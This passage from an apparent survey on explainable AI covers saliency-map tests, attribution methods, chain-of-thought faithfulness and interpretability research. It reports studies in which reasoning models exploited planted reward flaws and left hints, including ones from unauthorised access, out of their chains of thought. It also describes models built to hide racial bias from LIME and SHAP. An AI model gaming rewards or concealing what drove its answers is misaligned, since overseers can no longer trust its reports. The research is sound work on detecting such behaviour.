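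Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the saliency map that drops negative gradients on the way back through the network) all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. They also did no better than a simple edge detector, which marks outlines without using the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute maps for 15 copies of an image, each with random noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

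These results don't show that the other maps were unfaithful, because ROAR tests new networks instead of the one that the maps explained. Suppose that the scanner's marker on the hospital's X-rays and the cloudy patch each give the right answer 90% of the time, and that a model uses only the marker. A faithful explanation would highlight only the marker. If a researcher deletes the marker from every X-ray and retrains, the new model will learn to use the patch and still get 90% right, so ROAR would give the faithful explanation the worst possible score.

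Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with duplicated information. They remove pixels in several stages partly because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. ROAR therefore measures whether the highlighted pixels hold information that is missing from the rest of the image. This is useful to know about a dataset, but it doesn't answer the clinician's question about her model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is.

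### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the right labels.

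| Method | After scrambling the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more broken up |
| Integrated gradients | Object stays visible, but positive and negative credit no longer match the original | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still looks plausible |

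Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM fail. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector. A clinician would probably find such a map convincing because it traces the ribs and lungs sharply, but it would look nearly the same if the network had learned nothing. Integrated gradients is harder to judge. After several layers had been scrambled, a viewer could still make out the bird in one of the test photographs, although the map no longer reflected how a trained network recognises birds.

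Researchers have since questioned what a pass or a fail means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so any reasonable map will highlight it whether or not the network is trained. They avoided this problem by joining two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelling the pair by only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one, so it passed. They judged these maps by eye, but the result suggests that the earlier failure came at least partly from the choice of pictures. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that conclusions from images did not transfer directly to text.

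Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that a useless map of random noise scores very well on a common version of the test, because two maps of noise never resemble each other. They also argued that a faithful map should partly survive the scrambling. If the early layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever happens in the later layers, so a faithful map leaves it blank before and after scrambling. In their own comparison, scrambling the network and covering up parts of the image ranked the same methods in opposite orders. Guided backpropagation did badly on the first test but clearly beat plain and integrated gradients on the second.

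The scrambling test is still good for catching an explanation method that ignores the model altogether, but it is a poor way to choose among methods that do use it.

### Planting the reason

Researchers can create the missing ground truth themselves. Yona and Greenfeld's espresso is an example, since a network can reliably label the pairs only by using the right photograph. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) adds a watermark to every picture of one class and reassigns the labels to weaken their link with the original content. Without the reassignment, the network might still use the rest of the picture. If the labels were random apart from the watermark, a network choosing between two equally common classes could get only 50% right without using it. A network that gets 95% right must therefore be using the watermark, and a faithful explanation has to highlight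 it.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) used a related approach, training models for which the relative importance of some features was known in advance. Some explanation methods were more likely than others to assign importance to features that mattered little.

Planted reasons are usually much simpler than real ones. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely synthetic settings, concedes that they "may appear primitive" compared with networks trained on real data. A method that misses an obvious watermark is unlikely to do better on a real X-ray, but one that finds it may still fail when a model combines hundreds of faint clues.

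Medical researchers often score a heatmap by how much it overlaps a radiologist's outline of a tumour, as if the outline were a planted reason. But the outline shows where the disease is, which may not be the part of the image the model used. If a model relies on a scanner's marker, a faithful heatmap would highlight the marker, miss the tumour and get a bad score. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, argues that improving the overlap does not by itself show that the classifier relies more on the tumour.

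### When explanations disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists minded when the methods identified different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

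Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a model rated a borrower as risky. One lists debt (raises the risk), income (lowers it) and age (raises it), in that order. The other lists debt (raises it), age (lowers it) and income (lowers it).

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that both lists contain | 3 of 3 |
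| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and sign | 1 of 3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Overall similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

They applied the measures to six methods. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement between methods was mostly below 0.1. For a network trained on criminal defendants' records, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

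In a separate online study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input, a relative of integrated gradients, in 7%. Their reasons often had little to do with the specific case. Some preferred a method for its theory or because its paper was more recent, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition, which tests plausibility. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

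When LIME and SHAP disagree, both explanations can be right, because the two methods measure different things. But a loan officer who sees only two lists of features cannot tell whether the lists differ for that reason or because an explanation is wrong.

### When the tests disagree

The two participants who wanted to measure faithfulness would have had to choose a measure. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) reports that Quantus, a software package for evaluating explanations, offers more than 30 measures of their quality. The paper advises against relying on faithfulness scores alone because they can be unreliable and inconsistent. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures, comprehensiveness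 and sufficiency, are variants of the deletion test. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score after removing the features that the explanation names, where a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after removing all the other features, where a small drop is good.

An invented example shows how they can conflict. A lender's model adds 50 points of risk if an applicant has made late payments, defaulted on a loan, or both, and another 30 if she has high debt. An applicant with all three problems gets 80 points, and the lender refuses her. One explanation is her late payments, and another is her debt.

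| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Drop (smaller is better) | Score without this feature | Drop (larger is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 50 | 30 | 80 | 0 |
| Debt | 30 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

The late payments rank higher on sufficiency, and the debt ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Both rankings are correct. If an applicant asks which problem, on its own, counted most against her, she should hear about the late payments. If she asks which single problem to fix, she should hear about the debt, because the default would keep her score at 80 even without the late payments.

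Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to justify a measure by what the explanation is used for. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they reject. These notices have to give the principal reasons for the refusal. They examine one bank's proposed method for picking those reasons and find that the law and the purpose of the notice support some of its choices but do not settle others.

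### Hiding a bias from LIME and SHAP

A company may also want its explanations to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that this is possible. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of a case, which tend to look different from real people's records. Slack and colleagues built models that judged real people entirely by race or sex but switched to a harmless feature when a record looked artificial, so the explanations were based mostly on the harmless behaviour.

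They tried this on data about criminal defendants, crime rates in American communities, and German borrowers. They report that the standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or sex as important in any of the test cases. Agreement between the two methods would have falsely reassured a regulator, since both had the same weakness. A simpler check, comparing the models' decisions on real records, would have exposed them at once. The model for defendants labelled every Black defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk.

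### What an attribution cannot tell

Even with an honest developer and a correct calculation, an attribution may not answer the user's question. Suppose that an applicant earns £40,000 and wants to know whether a small raise would improve her credit score. Two lenders' models give these scores (again invented) at different incomes, with everything else about her unchanged:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
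|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 20 | 20 |
| £30,000 | 40 | 60 |
| £40,000 (the applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| £50,000 | 60 | 40 |
| £90,000 | 40 | 40 |

Half the people in the background group earn £10,000 and half earn £90,000, so the average score is 30. If only income affects the score, its SHAP value in both models is the applicant's score minus that average, 50 − 30 = +20. But a raise to £50,000 would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B.

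Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the background average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own. The theorem also assumes that the background includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, including ones made of straight pieces joined together. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

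The proof works like the table. Take any behaviour near the applicant, rising or falling, and any attribution. It is always possible to bend the model farther away, where the background cases are, until the method gives exactly that attribution. So a rising model and a falling model can have the same attribution, and no rule that looks only at attributions can tell them apart. In symbols, any such rule has

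specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the rule's success rate on the falling model it handles worst, and specificity is its success rate on the rising model it handles worst. If a rule's sensitivity is at least 80%, its specificity is at most 20%. Guessing "falling" at random 80% of the time, without using the attribution, would do just as well. The same limit applies to rules for deciding whether a model responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

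This result covers the worst case, and training might produce only well-behaved models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the models responded. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the input. On images, none of the methods did much better than guessing.

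Their remedy is to state the question precisely and put it to the model. The applicant's question needs no attribution, because the lender can run the model again with an income of £50,000. To find out whether a model responds to a feature anywhere in a range, the software can try random values, and the chance of detecting a response after n tries is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is the width of the range and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each try has a 40% chance of success, and five tries have a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply if features may act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

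### What attributions do answer

A defender of SHAP can reply that +20 was correct, because the applicant's score is 20 points above the background average and her income accounts for all of the difference. Attributions explain why a score differs from the average, and the theorem shows only that this is a different question from what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues agree that the two questions are poorly matched, and that for linear models the attributions are enough to answer both.

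The reply is a sound defense of the method, but it is less help to users, who tend to ask the second question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That doesn't follow, because a feature can matter a great deal and still leave the output at the average.

An explanation can also answer a narrow question correctly and still be useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the example of gradients for a model whose output moves in steps, such as a decision tree. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, which is correct but doesn't help the user. For similar reasons, the fact that SHAP's contributions add up to the right total is not evidence of quality. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that complete methods, whose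 contributions add up to that total by design, pass this test trivially.

Retraining creates another limit, because the new version of a model may rely more on a different one of two closely related features. A ranking that stays the same for both versions must then be wrong about one version, unless it leaves the two features unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general, computer-checked proof of this. A bank that reports one stable list of important features across yearly updates may therefore have to treat some of them as tied.

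Recent measurements still show that attributions differ widely from what models do. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing each feature. The correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effect and −0.05 for its direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear classifier correlated better with direction, at 0.41.

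A reader can't tell from an explanation's fluency whether it is faithful to the model. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), AI agents wrote explanations of other models' behaviour, and an evaluator used each explanation to predict what the model would do in new situations. When asked why a model had acted as it did, a standard agent scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency but 0.08 for faithfulness. The benchmark had only ten such questions, and the paper's proposed method did better.

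## How far can researchers read a language model's reasoning?

A language model can write out its reasoning in ordinary words, which an image network or a credit model cannot do. Researchers can study those words or the activity inside the network as it produces them. The words are easy to read but may omit what decided the answer. The internal activity is closer to the calculation, but researchers can so far follow only parts of it.

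### Why models write out their steps

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or alongside its answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through a fixed number of layers. A single pass can't solve a problem that needs more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out. But when the model writes a step down, the result becomes part of the input for the next pass, so later passes can build on it.

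Suppose a physician asks a language model whether a 70-kilogram patient can take 15 mg of a drug per kilogram every six hours when the daily limit is 4,000 mg. The model can write "70 × 15 = 1,050" and "1,050 × 4 = 4,200", then compare the result with the limit. DeepSeek-R1 similarly spelled out "DEEPSEEK" to count the Ds.

Each pass takes in the whole prompt as well as the written steps, so both can affect the answer. If the prompt includes a note that a senior colleague has approved the dose, it can push the model towards "yes" even if the note never appears in the chain of thought. Training does little to prevent this. Pretraining teaches the model to write reasoning that resembles people's, and later reinforcement learning usually rewards a right answer regardless of the text before it.

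### The hint experiments

Researchers measure how often a model's explanation leaves out a deciding factor by adding one to the prompt themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with an added bias. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was option A, and in others, the user suggested an answer. The bias lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models gave reasons for the wrong answers they had switched to. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

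Developers had not trained those models to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a similar experiment on two models that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. Four of the six kinds of hint were fairly innocent, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. The other two involved misconduct: grading code that gave away the answer, and a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access.

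The researchers counted only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it, and they corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. In those cases the hint had almost certainly changed the answer, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it.

| Share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
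|---|---|---|
| All six kinds of hint | 25% | 39% |
| The two kinds involving misconduct | 20% | 29% |

Claude's chains of thought averaged about 2,060 tokens when they left out the hint and 1,440 when they mentioned it, so a longer chain isn't necessarily more complete. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Further reinforcement learning on tasks that call for more reasoning raised the rate of mentions at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other.

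Chen and colleagues also trained models in six settings where a planted flaw let them earn a high reward without solving the task. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, fewer than 2% of their chains of thought contained any mention of it.

Using a hint takes almost no work, since the model only has to copy an option. These results show that a chain of thought often omits influences that are this easy to use, but they are weaker evidence about problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

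### How much the written steps reveal

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that people should not treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. Of the 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought they examined, about a quarter presented the text as a way to interpret the model. Their argument is based partly on hint experiments and partly on how the networks are built. A network processes many pieces of information in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences, so the text can describe at most part of that processing.

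Models also correct errors without acknowledging them. In one of the paper's examples, a model calculates that the long side of a triangle is 16, and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13. The later steps can't have come from the written 16, so some of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

Other experiments show that a model's answer can depend heavily on its written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. It often changed on algebra word problems, so the model must have been using the steps, but it hardly ever changed on easy science questions, which means the model could have answered those without them.

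METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with hints that took several steps to decode. When a model had to write out the decoding to use a hint, its chain of thought nearly always showed those steps.

Both findings could be true, because a chain of thought can be necessary for an answer and still be incomplete. In the drug example, the model may need to write "4,200" and then answer "yes" because of the colleague's approval. The physician could check the multiplication and see that the answer doesn't follow from it, but she would not learn why the model said "yes".

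The case for relying on written reasoning depends on models needing to write it out to solve problems, and newer models seem to need to for fewer problems. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring the model than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rates that Chen and colleagues measured in 2025 do not apply to these models.

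### Why one neuron can have several meanings

The other approach starts from the network's units, or neurons. Early studies found that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Because of them, a researcher can't simply name the one concept each neuron stands for and read off which are active.

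The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a particular combination of activations across many neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and has to keep track of three concepts. It could use these directions:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
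| Fever | 1 | 0 |
| Cough | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rash | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's numbers, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If the text mentions only fever, the activations are 1 and 0. The check for fever gives 1, and the checks for cough and rash both give −0.5, which becomes zero. All three results are correct, although neuron 1 is involved in all three concepts and has no definite meaning by itself.

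The scheme breaks down when concepts occur together. With cough and rash both present, the activations add up to −1 and 0, and the check for each gives only 0.5. A network can tolerate such errors if most concepts rarely occur together. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for a very large number of directions that barely interfere with each other.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to recover these directions. It takes the list of activations x from one layer and describes it as a sum of features. (In this field, a feature is a direction inside the network rather than a piece of the input.) The strength of feature i is

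aᵢ = max(0, x · eᵢ + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is the direction that the autoencoder looks for and cᵢ sets the threshold. It then tries to rebuild the activations from the strengths:

x̂ = b + Σ aᵢ uᵢ

where uᵢ is the direction that feature i contributes and b is a constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which forces most of them to zero. (Training also keeps each uᵢ at a fixed length, since the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long.)

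The number λ sets the balance between a complete description of the activations and a short one, and no rule identifies its right value. Suppose one description has an error of 2 and a total strength of 40, and another has an error of 8 and a total strength of 15. With λ at 0.1, their losses are 6 and 9.5, so training favours the first, more complete description. Raising λ to 0.5 changes the losses to 22 and 15.5, so training favours the shorter one.

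After training, a person or another model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activations.

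### Tracing an answer

A list of active features doesn't show how one led to another. To trace that, researchers use a variant of the autoencoder called a transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it is given, while a transcoder predicts the output of part of the network from its input, so it can stand in for that part. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces every attention and neuron layer of GPT-2, an early language model, with transcoders. The attention-layer transcoders typically use 10 to 20 active features per token.

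Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace the neurons with transcoder features, run a prompt, and hold the attention pattern fixed at the values it had on that prompt. The effect of one feature on a later one is then just

effect = strength of the first feature × weight of the connection

These effects add up, so the researchers can work backwards from the answer and find which features contributed most, then which features contributed to those. They delete the weak connections, group similar features, and draw the rest as a graph. They include whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce as unexplained "error". To check the result, they suppress a group of features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

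*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other handled only the last digits, with a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The model answered 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

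When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method is correct, but the graph showed a different one. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts that people wrote, and learned to add in whatever way reduced its errors, and nothing in training required its explanation to match its method.

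The model gave this description after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying first, those digits would have been part of its input, and the description might have been more accurate. An operator who asks a chatbot "How did you get that?" after it has answered gets a less reliable account than working written out before the answer.

Other researchers have found small mechanisms without autoencoders. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identified six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". The paper measured how much removing neurons changed the model's predictions, on a scale where 0 means no change. Removing the six neurons changed the predictions by 4.99. Removing all the other neurons in those layers, except four that are always on, changed them by only 0.053. If the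 scale uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a word the model had been certain of would fall to a probability of about 0.7% in the first case and 95% in the second.

### What the traces leave out

An attribution graph describes a simplified substitute for the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, the best substitute for a small test model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time when it ran without the error terms. The researchers also reported that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Published examples, such as the addition example, are successes, so they make the method look more successful than it would usually be on a new prompt.

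Reading the graphs is also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. A prompt that includes a patient's file can contain thousands of words.

A graph is also a local explanation. Reading the weights between features directly would give a global one, but superposition makes this difficult. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which suggests a connection the model never uses. They studied a one-layer model because it was simple enough to examine closely.

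Anthropic says it has tried to save labour by training Claude to translate its internal activations directly into readable text. It also reports finding a kind of mental workspace whose contents do not appear in the model's output. The translations are much easier to use than a graph, but, like a chain of thought, they may be plausible without being faithful.

Some findings may be artefacts of the methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field with brain imaging, where researchers once scanned a dead salmon and, using the standard analysis of the time, found brain activity that seemed to track human emotions. The paper cites studies in which feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate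 and testing it against explicit alternatives.

Simple methods often do better than sparse autoencoders at practical tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of controlling and monitoring two of Google's Gemma models. Prompting was the best way to make a model write about a chosen concept, and additional training came second. For detecting a concept in the model's activity, the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept worked better than a matching autoencoder feature. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has discussed cases in which classifiers trained on raw activations beat autoencoder features at detecting hallucinations and harmful intent, according to the podcast notes *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*.

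### Are networks "already clean"?

In November 2026, news reports suggested that black-box models might be easier to interpret than people had feared. One of them, *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, 2026), also quoted South African experts who called the findings unverified. The reports originated with an October essay by Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped discover polysemantic neurons.

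In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the early evidence, and that most neurons can be understood without an autoencoder. He made ordinary improvements to the design of the image network from the early studies and retrained it. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) recounts that the neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both have.

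In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata examined both "poles" of each neuron, its positive and negative activations. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The difference comes partly from better tools and partly from what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata counts that as natural growth from a single job, but a stricter judge might count several. He warns against putting much weight on the exact percentage.

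In a technical companion published on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

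In ordinary use, a description that gives the right verdict 95% of the time could still produce mostly false alarms. If the neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real case. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

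The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the increase in error to 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. For the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share rises from 7.8% to about 18% when a group of neurons that is always on is included.

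Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line label, a person reading one label per second would need 79 hours to read the labels for a single token. Being able to read individual neurons, which is what Cammarata's 90% refers to, is therefore different from being able to read an answer. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure.

Other work supports a weaker version of the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two things that seem unrelated, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making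 a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find superposition in the residual stream rather than in MLP neurons, because the need for compression is much greater there. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. If she is right, labelled neurons would still pass information through a channel in which concepts overlap.

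Critics doubt that the essay changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* collects three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far.

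### From understanding to use

Two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped treating a complete account of a model as their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His team now works on detecting problems that a model does not put into words, and on finding out why a model has misbehaved.

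In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should judge their work by whether anyone can act on it. They ask how precisely a paper specifies an action and how well it tests that action. A method that edits a fact in a model and shows that the edit works scores high on both criteria, while a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low. They blame the shortage of useful results partly on incentives, since a paper can be accepted for a new method alone, and partly on unrealistic experiments, many of which study a single next token although users read whole answers.

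Orgad and colleagues want papers to be explicit about who could use a finding, because people need different things. A developer can retrain a model, while a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. A finding such as "Layers 7 and 9 interact together" helps neither of them. An obvious objection is that useful applications often grow out of research that wasn't aimed at any. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is valuable, and credit early studies of circuits with laying the groundwork for later methods.

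### What operators can use now

An operator can use a chain of thought as a list of claims to check. The physician can redo 70 × 15 and look up the daily limit, and a mistake in either is a good reason to reject the answer. The colleague's approval may still have affected the answer even if the text doesn't mention it. To find out, she can delete the approval from the prompt and ask again, running each version several times because the answers vary. Bilodeau and colleagues proposed the same remedy for attributions, which is to test the model directly. She should also check whether she is reading the original chain of thought, because some companies show users a summary instead.

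A hospital mostly cannot study a language model's internal workings itself. Orgad and colleagues point out that most methods need the model's weights and activations, and the developers of many leading models do not release these. A hospital that uses such a model over the internet has to rely on whatever the developer chooses to examine. Even with an open model, it would need staff who know the specialised software.

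Operators are more likely to benefit indirectly, from alarms that a developer builds into the product. According to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the Japanese internet company Rakuten uses a detector based on a model's internal activity to find personal data in text, so that it can avoid passing the data on. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two analysts at Barclays discuss a method for monitoring AI in this way. Building a detector doesn't have to involve a detailed understanding of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons picked out by an AI agent or a simple similarity search generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Such an alarm can alert an operator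 to an answer that needs a second look, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at that answer.

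## Can explanations reveal that a model uses a shortcut?

Developers often recommend explanations as a way to find flaws that accuracy scores miss, and shortcuts are the usual example. Experiments support this use when the shortcut is easy to see and the person looking has some idea of what it might be, but the evidence is much weaker when the person doesn't know what to look for.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

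The best-known demonstration is in the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

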